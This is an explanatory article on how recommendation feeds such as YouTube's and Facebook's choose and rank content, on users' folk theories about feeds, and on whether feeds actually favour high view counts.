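# Recommendation feeds: what users believe about them, and how users find content by search and subscription instead

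## How feeds choose what to show, and the other ways to find content

A recommendation feed is a list of items, such as videos or posts, that an online service selects and orders for a user who has not asked for any particular item. YouTube's homepage, TikTok's For You page and the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X all work largely this way. The companies describe the selection in outline but publish few of the exact rules, so users form their own informal beliefs about it, which researchers call folk theories. One folk theory is that feeds favour items that already have many views and therefore show sensational content, meaning content made to provoke more feeling or curiosity than its substance warrants. Some people respond by avoiding the feed, searching for what they want and relying on sources they have picked, although these alternatives still leave some choices to the service.

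### Four routes to one video

One way for a gardener to find a video on pruning apple trees is to look through YouTube's homepage. YouTube's software picks the handful of videos shown there from billions, based on what this gardener and similar viewers have watched. A pruning video appears only if the software predicts that the gardener will want one.

When a gardener searches for "prune apple tree", those words determine which videos are eligible to appear, but the service still chooses their order. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* describes the same process on Facebook, where the system collects results relevant to the search words and then scores them. The service may also influence what users search for. YouTube suggests searches based on the user's search and watch history and on what other people have searched for, according to *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*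 (2024).

A subscription is a standing request to receive what a chosen creator or source publishes. A following feed shows only items from accounts the user has chosen, usually newest first. The drawback is that the source chooses the subjects. A gardener who subscribes to an orchard's channel won't get a pruning video from it until the orchard makes one.

The gardener might also get a link from a friend or a gardening forum. In that case, someone outside the service picked the exact video, and the service only plays it.

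In practice, the ways of finding videos overlap. YouTube explained in a 2021 post on its recommendation system that the homepage mixes personalised recommendations, subscriptions and news. An "Up Next" panel also suggests videos beside the one that is playing, so even someone who arrives through a friend's link sees recommendations. Researchers therefore need a rule for classifying how people reach a video. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) logged participants' browsing with a browser extension and treated the page viewed immediately before a video as the source of the visit. This rule is workable, but it captures only the last step. A video opened from the subscriptions page counts as subscription viewing even if the viewer first found the channel through the feed.

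### From the whole catalogue to one list

Feeds choose what to show in stages, because no service can run an elaborate calculation on every item it holds each time someone opens the app. A method that needs little computation narrows the field, and a more demanding one orders what remains. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016), the standard historical account, by engineers at Google, describes one model for generating candidates and a separate model for ranking them, which means ordering them by score with the highest first.

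The first model cut millions of videos down to hundreds, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). It turned the user's watch history, search history, location and demographic details into a list of numbers representing that user's tastes. Each video also had a list of numbers, and training adjusted both lists so that users were close to the videos they were likely to watch next. The model could then find candidates quickly by looking up the nearest videos. Because search history was an input, a gardener's searches for pruning videos also affected what the homepage offered later.

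Because the second model had only hundreds of videos to process, it could use hundreds of features for each one. The most informative features described how the user had interacted with the same video or similar ones before. The engineers trained the model to predict expected watch time, which is the average time the user would spend on a video if YouTube showed it. They used past showings, both clicked and unclicked, and weighted each clicked one by the time the person then spent watching.

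A standard logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are the number of clicked showings divided by the number of unclicked ones. Weighting each click by its watch time replaces the number of clicks with total watch time. The resulting odds are close to the average watch time per showing, as long as people click on only a small share of what they see. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The weighted odds are 100 minutes divided by 980 unclicked showings, or about 0.102, while the true average is 100 minutes divided by 1,000 showings, or 0.1. The engineers preferred this target to the click rate because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish.

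A model trained on past viewing tends to favour older videos, which have a longer record, over new uploads. To correct for this, the engineers also included the age of each training example as a feature and set it to zero when making live predictions.

A decade later the process is much the same, but it includes more predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers the posts that Facebook suggests to a user, including those from Pages and groups the user may not follow. The system gathers a portion of Facebook's public content, leaving out what breaks the company's rules. It then uses signals, which are recorded facts about the user and the post, to predict how the user will respond. The predictions include how long the user will look at the post and whether the user will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, join a group or dismiss the post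 by clicking an "X". Finally, the system puts the posts in order. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, from March 2025, gives figures for these stages. A lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos, and the system then scores the top 200 and orders them by score.

Turning many predictions into one order requires a way of adding them up. The usual one is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

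Here u is the user, i is an item such as a video, and a is an action the user might take, such as liking or sharing it. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that user u will take action a if the service shows item i. The weight wₐ sets how much that action counts, and it is negative for actions that express dislike. Σₐ means that the system multiplies the weight by the probability for every action it predicts and adds the results. Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula with its weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). X, as Twitter is now named, still described its score in May 2026 as a weighted combination of predictions.

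In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 5 and hiding the post has a weight of −20. The system predicts that the gardener has a 10% chance of liking a pruning video, a 1% chance of sharing it and a 0.1% chance of hiding it, so the video scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. A video of a man felling a tree onto his own car has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a share and a 1.2% chance of being hidden, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.24 = 0.06. The second video is twice as likely to be liked or shared, but it ranks lower. If hiding had a weight of −5 instead, the tree-felling video would score 0.24 and rank above the pruning video, which would score 0.145. Because the weights can change the order, knowing which actions a service predicts is not enough to work out what its feed will favour.

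In real systems, the weights in the formula can depend on u and i as well as on a. Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models to rank posts from friends and followed accounts, and that the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the post. For example, time spent reading is a better guide than likes for someone who never presses the Like button. YouTube similarly gives less weight to shares from people who share everything. The terms can also be predicted minutes or predicted opinions instead of the probability of a click or a like. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trains a model on the answers to estimate how everyone else would have rated them, and counts time as "valued" only where the rating is four or five. Meta surveys users about whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers in the same way.

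A post or video with a high score can still appear low in the feed. Facebook applies further checks to videos after scoring them, spreads out posts from the same Page or group, and then adds recommended posts and advertisements. YouTube demotes videos that its classifiers mark as close to breaking its rules, even if their predicted watch time is high.

### Views, watch time, engagement and personalisation

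Users see the view count more often than any other quantity in this process. It is the public number of times an item has been played or shown, under the service's definition of a view. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025), the count includes repeat views by the same user, so a million views can come from fewer than a million people.

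Watch time is the total time users spend watching an item, and ranking videos by it can reverse their order by view count. A clip with a million views averaging 30 seconds has about 8,300 hours of watch time, while a tutorial with 100,000 views averaging ten minutes has about 16,700. Watch time also differs from retention, the share of a video that people stay for. Some creators once shortened their videos to raise retention, but YouTube told them this would not help because its system was optimising for how much a video added to a longer viewing session. "Watch time" can therefore refer to one video or to a whole session, and a short video that leads people to watch others may add a lot to the session despite having little watch time of its own.

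Engagement, the broadest of these terms, covers recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, including watch time. Meta separates explicit signals, such as a like or a comment, from implicit ones, such as viewing a post. Both are records of behaviour from which the motive has to be inferred, since an angry comment and a grateful one are both recorded as comments.

Personalisation is a property of the ranking, not of the item. A ranking is personalised if it depends on what the service has recorded or inferred about the individual user. The gardener and a teenager who watches only football see the same view count under the pruning video, but P(a | u, i) differs between them, and so does the video's place in their feeds. A list sorted by view count alone would be identical for both.

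### How much use comes through recommendations

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, most viewing came from searches and from links shared elsewhere, but this soon changed. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022), which reviews the early research, cites a 2010 study that found the list of related videos was the main source of views for most videos on the site, and a 2011 study that attributed only 8–16% of views to outside links and friends' suggestions. *On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity* (2014) found that YouTube's internal features, such as related videos, mattered most for videos that had appeared on its top lists, while search mattered more for videos in a random sample.

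The best-known figure dates from January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said at a trade show that recommendations drove 70% of watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). The figure is now almost nine years old and came without a definition. The homepage mixes subscriptions with recommendations, so a click there on a new video from the orchard's channel could be counted as either. In its 2021 post, YouTube gave no percentage and said only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search. A lawyer for Google told a court in early 2025 that clicks on links in Google's search results, one of the smaller routes, account for roughly less than 1% of YouTube views, according to Search Engine Land's *Google lawyer*. The lawyer was defending Google against a rival video site,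 and the figure leaves out searches made on YouTube itself.

Newer and firmer numbers come from an antitrust case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, accused Meta of monopolising the market for apps that connect friends and family. The judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, and the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), draws on internal data from January 2025. Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Original posts from friends made up fewer than 15% of the posts users saw in Facebook's News Feed and 5% of those in Instagram's. Over two years, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. On TikTok, users spent more than 70% of their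 time on the For You feed.

The remaining 83% of Facebook time includes time spent on Pages and groups that users chose to follow, so not all of it comes from recommendations. Meta calls posts from friended or followed accounts "connected" and all others "unconnected", and the friends' figure covers only part of the connected share. The split is clearer on Instagram, where Americans spend most of their time on Reels, its short videos. Reels are entirely unconnected, so more than half of Americans' Instagram time goes to posts from accounts they haven't friended or followed. Ranking also affects more than recommended posts, because Facebook's main feed scores and orders posts from friends too.

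Meta had an interest in showing that friends' posts had become a minor part of its apps, since the FTC's case depended on the opposite, but the court accepted the figures after a trial of more than six weeks. The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case. The argument reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) is about when a monopoly must exist, not how people spend their time.

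Measuring use by time is also bound to make feeds look large. If the gardener finds a three-minute pruning video by searching, watches it, and then scrolls through recommendations for half an hour, the feed accounts for 91% of the visit, even though the gardener came only for the pruning video.

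## What people believe about feeds and how they come to believe it

Folk theories are people's informal beliefs about how a system works, which they use to explain or predict what it does. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes them as intuitive explanations of a technology's outcomes, effects or consequences. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) adds that they guide how people react to and behave towards the technology.

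A folk theory can be true. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, interviewed 18 YouTube users, and four of them gave much the same example: after someone searches for how to tune a guitar, YouTube starts recommending guitar videos. The YouTube system that Google's engineers described in 2016 did use search history as an input. The four users had worked this out from what they saw, without such a description. DeVito and colleagues argue that people care more about whether a folk theory is useful than whether it is true, so a theory that helps a user reach a goal is "good enough" for that user.

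### What counts as a folk theory

Someone can know that a feed leaves things out without having any theory of how it chooses. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* quote a Facebook user who had over 900 friends, seemed to see only 30 of them, and concluded that "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is exactly". Being aware that an algorithm exists helps this user explain why posts are missing, but gives no reason to expect one friend's post over another's.

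A viewer told Alvarado and colleagues that on YouTube, videos that "are more successful appear first". This belief is a folk theory because it gives a cause for a video's position and lets the viewer predict which of two videos will rank higher.

A viewer's folk theory of a feed falls short of a mental model, which is an internal representation of a system that a person can run step by step to predict what the system will do. Suppose a popular football clip competes with an obscure pruning video for a place in a gardener's feed. A theory that leaves open whether the gardener's viewing history counts can't predict which one will appear. DeVito and colleagues compare a mental model to a functional blueprint, and describe folk theories as less formal and less mechanical but wider in scope. The difference is one of degree, and some researchers treat the two terms as comparable. Alvarado and colleagues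 avoided the term "mental model" because viewers don't operate YouTube's recommender directly, so nobody can watch them run a model of it, and because YouTube has published no full account against which to check one.

Another viewer in the same study spoke of "a whole team of psychologists" who keep people on YouTube for profit. This is an opinion about the company's motives that would fit almost any feed. It would become a folk theory if the viewer added a mechanism, for instance that YouTube recommends upsetting videos because upset people keep watching. The researchers counted the remark as a belief about what influences recommendations, so published lists of user beliefs can include such opinions.

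The view-count theory, the belief that high view counts bring sensational videos into the feed, is a folk theory because it links a cause to an effect.

### Noticing that a feed selects

In the mid-2010s, many Facebook users didn't know that the feed chose which posts to show them. Eslami and colleagues recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas so that the group roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. All but one used Facebook daily. The researchers asked each of them to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed, Facebook's main feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) believed that every story from their friends and followed pages appeared there. If they missed one, they thought they had scrolled past it or hadn't visited often enough.

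The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool they had built to display everything a person's friends had posted beside the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Some participants had been attributing the effects of Facebook's selection to their friends' behaviour. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. One thought that a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account, and another had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that the two weren't close.

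The 15 people who already knew about the filtering used Facebook more actively. They opened it an average of 27 times a day, compared with seven for the others, although a few very heavy users pulled that average up. All 15 posted at least occasionally and had tried at least one setting that changes what the feed shows. They included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, and who had therefore seen statistics on how many people each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn of the algorithm by engaging with it actively, and that exposure alone isn't enough. Knowing about the algorithm could also lead people to engage more, since someone who knows that Facebook filters posts has a reason to look for the settings.

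Four years later, 16 of the 18 people (89%) in Alvarado and colleagues' study knew that YouTube recommends videos. The participants were aged 37 to 60, lived in Belgium, Costa Rica or Germany, and had university degrees but no training in computing. They only had to say they knew about the recommendations and point to them on a screen where YouTube labels them, while the Facebook users had to realise that a feed with no such label was incomplete. The difference between 37.5% and 89% is therefore not evidence that awareness rose.

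More recent interviews suggest that the idea of an algorithm has become familiar, at least to some groups. In 2024, the communication researcher Pranav Malhotra interviewed 30 urban Indians, mostly upper-middle-class, for an article in *New Media & Society* (announced in the University of Michigan's *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians’ beliefs about algorithms*). Most interviewees used the word "algorithm" even though Malhotra kept it out of the questions until the end. Some said that "the masses" knew nothing about algorithms, so knowing about them may also be a way to show status.

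### What people think decides the order

The Facebook sessions also produced the best-known list of folk theories, which Eslami's team published separately in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). Both papers draw on the same sessions, so they are not independent evidence. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten theories, with quotations from participants.

| Theory | What the user thinks affects what appears |
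|---|---|
| Personal engagement | How often the user interacts with the person posting |
| Global popularity | How many people like the post or comment on it |
| Format | Whether the post is text, a photo or a video |
| Narcissus | How much the user has in common with the person posting |
| Original content | Whether the person made the photo or passed on someone else's |
| Control panel | The user's settings and past decisions to hide things |
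| Loud and quiet friends | How much each friend posts |
| Eye of Providence | An all-seeing Facebook's knowledge of the user, such as political leanings |
| Fresh blood | Whether the friendship is new |
| Randomness | Chance |

The global popularity theory comes closest to the view-count theory. One user explained that the more people like a story or comment on it, "the more people get to see it". But likes and comments differ from views, because playing a video adds to its view count whatever the viewer thinks of it. The global popularity theory also doesn't imply that popular posts are sensational.

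The researchers also asked participants how they would take control of their feeds, and the answers drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. According to Quartz, eight participants could think of no way to change their feeds. This makes sense because users can change whom they interact with and which settings they choose, but a single reader can do little about a post's popularity. Someone who thinks popularity decides everything has little reason to adjust the feed and more reason to find posts some other way. People who post can try to influence popularity, however. Some participants believed that likes and comments spread a post further, so they commented on their own posts to get them into more feeds.

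These theories came partly from the study itself. FeedVis gave participants visible hints of how the automation works, which the researchers call "seams". People who saw them could quickly develop theories, so some of the ten may have been only minutes old when the researchers recorded them. Seams are useful to designers who want users to understand a feed.

Alvarado and colleagues took more care to separate the beliefs people already held from those they accepted when prompted. Each participant first drew a map of everything they thought influenced their YouTube recommendations. After they ran out of ideas, the interviewer suggested more, including subscriptions, location, likes, sharing and comments. Many participants agreed that subscriptions and comments mattered, but nobody had mentioned either unprompted. View counts were not among the suggestions listed in the paper, so the people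 who mentioned them had probably thought of them unaided.

One of those people, who came close to the full view-count theory, hated videos of animals being mistreated but reasoned that many people watch such things, and that "probably YouTube is going to recommend those videos". The same participant expected to get songs that other people played often, whether or not they suited the listener. Another guessed that recommendations depended on how often people had already clicked on a video. The researchers sorted these and other beliefs into four groups: the user's own past actions, the activity of other users, the workings of the recommender (such as how it judges two videos to be similar), and company policy. They found no dominant factor and no general agreement.

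No participant mentioned how long people spend watching a video, although YouTube's engineers had described a system trained to predict it. A likely reason is that YouTube shows viewers the view count under every video but not the total watch time. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants readily agreed that sharing had an influence, and YouTube doesn't display the number of shares either.

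For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica and ran focus groups with 22 more, whom they asked to draw how Spotify works. They found two main theories, and popularity hardly featured in either. In one, Spotify is a kind of friend who watches what the listener does to suggest music, and people drew it with eyes, hands and a smile. In the other, it is a machine that the listener has to train. Some people held both. The participants were mostly heavy, satisfied users, who may have been more inclined than others to see Spotify as friendly or obedient.

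Another study of Spotify users, *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, arrived at seven theories, in four groups: agency, context, trust and feelings. The number of theories depends partly on how finely researchers divide what people tell them, so finding seven rather than two doesn't necessarily mean that the participants had more ideas.

In the Indian interviews, most people thought that Instagram responds to their own activity, but some thought that their friends' activity also shaped what they saw. One woman worried that her searches would show up in other people's feeds, as theirs seemed to show up in hers. Someone who believes this would see an unwanted video as a sign of what their friends watch, rather than of what is popular overall. Others believed that Instagram drew on their Google searches, their WhatsApp messages or conversations near their phones. The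 article's title quotes a participant who said, "They have my kundli". A kundli is a Hindu birth chart, and the phrase recalls the Eye of Providence theory from Illinois.

### How common the popularity theory is

Interviewing a few dozen people is a good way to discover that a belief exists. If 10% of users hold a belief, the chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen users holds it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. With 18 users, the chance is 85%. If only 2% of users hold the belief, the chance with 30 interviews is about 45%. These chances apply only if people mention what they believe, so methods for drawing beliefs out, such as maps and cards, matter.

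Small samples are much worse at measuring how common a belief is. Even if the 40 Facebook users had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share unaware of filtering, based on the 25 who were, would run from about 47% to 76%. For the 16 out of 18 who knew of YouTube's recommendations, it would be about 67% to 97%. None of these samples was random. DeVito and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 25 around one university, Alvarado and colleagues took only graduates, and Siles and colleagues looked for heavy users. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the ranges but would not remove those biases.

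In a 2021 study, a German research team interviewed 30 internet users in person and then ran a survey. The team drew five folk theories about algorithms from the interviews. The personal interaction theory is that algorithms respond to what the user does. The economic orientation theory is that they serve companies' commercial interests. The popularity theory is that they favour what is popular, and the categorisation theory is about how they sort things into categories. The algorithmic thinking theory is that algorithms on different services are connected and communicate with one another.

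The researchers then wrote 19 statements illustrating the five theories, keeping as close as possible to the interviewees' own explanations. Statements in technical language would have tested whether people understood the terms. They put the statements to 331 people from a commercial online panel, using quotas to match the German population in age, gender and education. Four of the five theories, including the popularity theory, were prevalent in this wider group, but the algorithmic thinking theory was not.

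This is the best evidence that belief in popularity extends well beyond the people who take part in interviews. If the panel is treated as a random sample, 331 respondents give a margin of error of at most about five points either way on any percentage, compared with about 15 points for a group of 40. Quotas make the group resemble the population in three respects, but people who join online panels may use the internet more than others and may know more about algorithms.

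The popularity theory is also broader than the view-count theory. The German study covered algorithms across people's internet use, so a respondent might have been thinking of a search engine or an online shop. Something can be popular because people buy it, like it or link to it, and none of these is the same as a high view count. The theory also doesn't include the claim that popular content is sensational. A person could accept it and be happy with the results, like someone who uses a bestseller list to find a good novel.

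Agreeing with a statement also takes less conviction than coming up with it, as the prompted answers about subscriptions on YouTube showed. And because the five theories are compatible, a respondent can believe that popularity matters, that their own history matters and that the company wants to make money. The survey does not show how much weight people give to popularity when the three conflict, which one would need to know to predict who will give up on the feed.

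The researchers attribute the weak support for the algorithmic thinking theory to its inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do. This explanation is puzzling because people often hold inaccurate beliefs. The Indian interviewees who connected their WhatsApp messages to Instagram held a similar one in 2024.

Larger surveys have asked different questions. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors for how they understood Facebook's News Feed and Twitter. With a second sample of 1,547 people, they reduced the metaphors to a smaller set of folk theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. They then repeated the analysis on another 1,597 people, a check that is rare in interview studies. But metaphors are better evidence of how people feel about a feed than of what they think it takes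 into account. *What is an algorithm?* surveyed 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States about what they associated with algorithms, not what they thought a feed would show them next.

### Where the theories come from

Most people seem to start from what they see in their own feeds. DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people about the service they posted to most, which was Facebook for 12, Instagram for ten and Twitter for six. The researchers made a card for each factor that an interviewee thought might affect who saw a post, and asked the person to arrange the cards to show how the service worked. They then asked where each idea had come from. In all, 89% of participants had drawn at least some of their ideas from the service itself, and half of the participants had combined what they observed there with outside information.

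People drew conclusions from patterns in what appeared in their feeds. One interviewee's brother liked pictures of cats but kept getting wrestling videos, which the interviewee attributed to a post featuring the wrestler John Cena that the brother had liked long before. People also drew conclusions from the absence of a pattern. An exchange student from Singapore ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts by friends in the United States didn't come ahead of posts by friends back home. Some people treated the buttons as evidence too. One reasoned that since Facebook offers a way to see less of a certain kind of content, the kind of content must affect what the feed shows.

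Each of these inferences has a weakness. The wrestling videos might have appeared because of something else the brother did. The Singapore posts might have ranked highly because the student interacted more with friends there, which would hide any effect of location. A person who sees only one feed, with everything changing at once, cannot separate these causes.

Others learned from friends, relatives and the press. One interviewee had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected what appeared on Facebook, and felt sure of it when a boyfriend said the same. He had got the idea from a post on the discussion site Reddit, so the apparent confirmation may have been just one stranger's opinion. DeVito and colleagues found that everyone who relied only on what they saw in the service had above-average internet skills, and everyone who relied only on outside information had below-average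 skills. The second group had at most three people, because all the other participants used at least some of what they saw in the service.

Likewise, only three of the 15 Facebook users in Illinois who knew about the filtering had learned of it from other people or news articles. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that with so much material on Facebook, something had to be choosing what they saw; some had done both. Alvarado and colleagues suggest that press reports may since have taught people that algorithms exist but not how they work. That would fit their interviews, in which people could list influences on their recommendations but not explain how those influences operated. However, the researchers did not ask where each belief had come from.

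People can also base their theories of how a feed works on what they believe about the company's motives. One person in DeVito and colleagues' study reasoned that Instagram makes money from celebrities and influencers, and so must put their posts at the top. The view-count theory may appeal for a similar reason, because a company that depends on attention would seem to gain by promoting what already has many views. But the same motive could lead a company to show each person something different, if that kept them watching longer.

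People also carry beliefs over from one service to another. One Spotify user told Siles and colleagues that it was "just like with Netflix", because both kept recommending the same things. Others understood Spotify by contrasting it with Apple Music. Someone could therefore form a theory on a site with a public list of its most popular videos, then apply that theory to a feed that works differently.

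Some users run deliberate tests. A student from India, whose Instagram photos had received little attention, noticed that search results seemed to depend on hashtags, the labels that users attach to posts. The student began adding them, got more attention from the intended audience, and concluded that distribution depended mainly on hashtags. DeVito and colleagues call the theory good enough whether or not it is technically correct. The test was weak because the later photos may also have been better, or the student may have had more followers by then. A stronger test would have been to post similar photos with and without hashtags, in random order, over the same weeks. Few people would do this, and the service could change its ranking halfway through.

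Acting on a theory also changes the evidence for it. Alvarado and colleagues describe a loop, first proposed in research on Facebook, in which users' beliefs affect what they do, which changes the data the algorithm receives and therefore what it shows them, and what they see then affects their beliefs. For example, a viewer who thinks that YouTube pushes videos with millions of views may open a few of them. A feed that responds to his viewing history may then offer more, which gives him good reason to think he was right, even if the feed is responding to his clicks and not to the view counts.

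### When the feed changes

Most people will revise a folk theory if given a reason. DeVito and colleagues tested this by having interviewees arrange their own cards, then handing them extra cards with factors from earlier research. The researchers judged 60.7% of the theories to be malleable, based on how people treated the new cards and how confident they sounded. One person who claimed to understand only 10 to 20% of Facebook's feed tripled the number of factors in their arrangement. The researchers judged another 28.6% to be rigid because their holders ignored the new cards or gave them low priority. One of these people rejected every new card, trusting personal observation instead. The remaining 10.7% were unclear.

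People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen for themselves, so facts about the ranking system may not easily change the mind of someone whose own feed seems full of popular rubbish. Moving cards around in an interview is also easy, and people may be less willing to revise their theories once they are back in front of the feed. To avoid pressuring people, the interviewers told them that there were no wrong answers and that the new cards had no special authority.

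Outside the laboratory, people are pushed to revise their beliefs about feeds because the services keep changing. DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks, giving them tasks in an online group, and interviewed them afterwards. DeVito chose them because controlling who sees a post can matter a great deal to, for example, someone whose family doesn't know they are gay. In an imagined case from the paper, a woman believes that Facebook matches posts to people's interests, so she fills her posts about queer life with keywords that her family would never look at. This works for a month, then Facebook changes something and the posts start reaching the wrong people.

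To revise her theory, the woman has to notice that something is different and then recognise it as a change in the service. Both are hard, because changes to a feed are often small and companies give few signs of them. There may also be another explanation, such as a cousin having shared the posts with her family. DeVito found that how people adapt depends on how sophisticated their theorising already is and on their relationship with the platform as a whole, for which the paper introduces the term "perceived platform spirit".

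DeVito counts any difference that users believe may affect them as a change, whether or not the company did anything. This is a sensible way to study behaviour, since people adapt to what they think has happened. But it also means that a revised theory isn't necessarily better. Someone who gets three sensational videos in a row by chance may decide that the algorithm has got worse and adopt a new theory to explain it.

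People may also give up on connecting cause and effect. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held seven workshops in 2024 with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants described how their feeds affected them and designed a feed that would suit them better. They had plenty of theories about cause and effect, but struggled to connect what they did, what the feed then showed them and how it made them feel. The researchers call this "entanglement" and identify three kinds of problems with telling the system what one wants and three with understanding its response.

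Watch time is the same whether a viewer finishes a video about panic attacks because it helps or because it is frightening and hard to turn off. In their designs, participants asked for ways to explain why they had watched something and to control directly what they saw. The workshops cannot show how common entanglement is. Two to four people talked together in each workshop, so they may have picked up theories from each other, and the researchers kept paraphrased notes instead of recordings. Most participants were under 26, and all had joined a study of how social media affects mental well-being, which is likely to attract people with complaints.

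## Do feeds rank by view count?

As an argument for avoiding feeds, the view-count theory has five steps:

1. Feeds favour items with many views.
2. Items that gather many views are disproportionately sensational.
3. So feeds oversupply sensational content.
4. Search and subscriptions escape that selection.
5. So someone who wants reliable content should search and subscribe.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the two premises before it alone, because a feed could favour popular videos and still filter out the sensational ones separately. Step 5 assumes that content is reliable if it isn't sensational, but a dull video can still be wrong about when to prune an apple tree. Even if step 1 is false, feeds might show too much sensational content for another reason, such as ranking by engagement.

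There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. The nearest example is a viewer who told Alvarado and colleagues that YouTube would probably recommend videos of animals being mistreated, because many people watch them. That covers roughly the first three steps, and it comes from one of 18 participants. Other studies found related beliefs. TikTok users often assume that engagement, posting time and hashtags drive recommendations, according to research cited in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), and the popularity theory in the German survey covers algorithms of every kind. No survey seems to have asked people whether they think feeds favour high view counts, or whether they search more as a result.

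### What "favour" could mean

The claim that feeds favour items with many views could mean that a service sorts items by view count, or that view count is one of many facts it uses to predict what a user will do. It could also mean only that items with many views appear in feeds more often than others, whatever the reason.

Popular items are almost certain to turn up often, because appearing in feeds is one of the main ways items get views. Suppose a site has 1,000 videos, ten with a million views each and 990 with 1,000 views each. The ten popular videos account for 91% of all views, so most of the time, someone watching a video is watching one with a million views, even if everyone arrives through links from friends. Someone who often sees high view counts in a feed can't tell from this whether the service used those counts to choose the videos.

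The best evidence on whether view counts help determine a feed's order is what the services have published about their ranking.

### YouTube's changes of aim

In 2008, YouTube's homepage did rank videos by popularity to create one big "Trending" page, according to the company's 2021 post. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos would see the latest sports and music videos there because those had the most views. Few people watched the videos they were shown on that page.

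YouTube later tailored its recommendations to each viewer, but it still aimed for views. A 2012 post by YouTube described its discovery features, meaning search and suggested videos, as "previously designed to drive views". Such a system looks for the video a person is most likely to click on next, which may have had few views so far, so this isn't the same as ranking by view count. The drawback was that a click counted even if the viewer left after four seconds.

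Some uploaders exploited this. The "Reply Girls" put cleavage in their thumbnails to attract clicks and copied the tags of popular videos. Cristos Goodrow, then an engineering director at YouTube, described a similar trick to WNYC Studios, in which a thumbnail shows a knockout punch but the video only shows someone talking about the fight. Goodrow said that YouTube had reordered its recommendations to emphasise what people watched over what they clicked on. He compared the change to a camera shop that stops recommending its best-selling model and starts asking customers how much they liked their cameras.

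When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, according to the 2021 post. The 2012 post reported that total viewing time rose. If both statements are right, the average view became more than 25% longer, because even an unchanged total spread over 80% as many views would make each one 25% longer (1/0.8 = 1.25). YouTube kept the change despite the drop, which suggests that it wasn't trying to maximise views.

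The 2012 change applied to search results as well as suggested videos. A viewer who searched to avoid YouTube's priorities would therefore have seen results ranked by those same priorities, which is a problem for step 4.

Watch time has a weakness too, since people can stay up late watching videos they later regret. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a YouTube spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube judged satisfaction from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. According to people familiar with its plans, it had also introduced two internal measures of success: the total time people spent on the site, including on comments, and "quality watch time", which the company had not finished defining. Both also influenced search results.

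By 2021, Goodrow was describing satisfaction as the most important consideration after "responsibility", YouTube's term for limiting harmful content. When a user asked whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one, he replied that it depended on which video the viewer was more likely to find satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021). YouTube still uses older measures alongside the surveys. In 2025, Search Engine Journal reported, from an interview with YouTube's Todd Beaupré, that click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) and watch time remained important.

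This evidence does not prove that YouTube ignores view counts. The 2021 post lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes as signals, but a later sentence adds "views". A 2019 YouTube post said the company had moved from views to satisfaction "a few years ago", although the 2012 post had already announced a move from views to watch time. YouTube uses the word "views" loosely, sometimes for a public total and sometimes for clicks in general.

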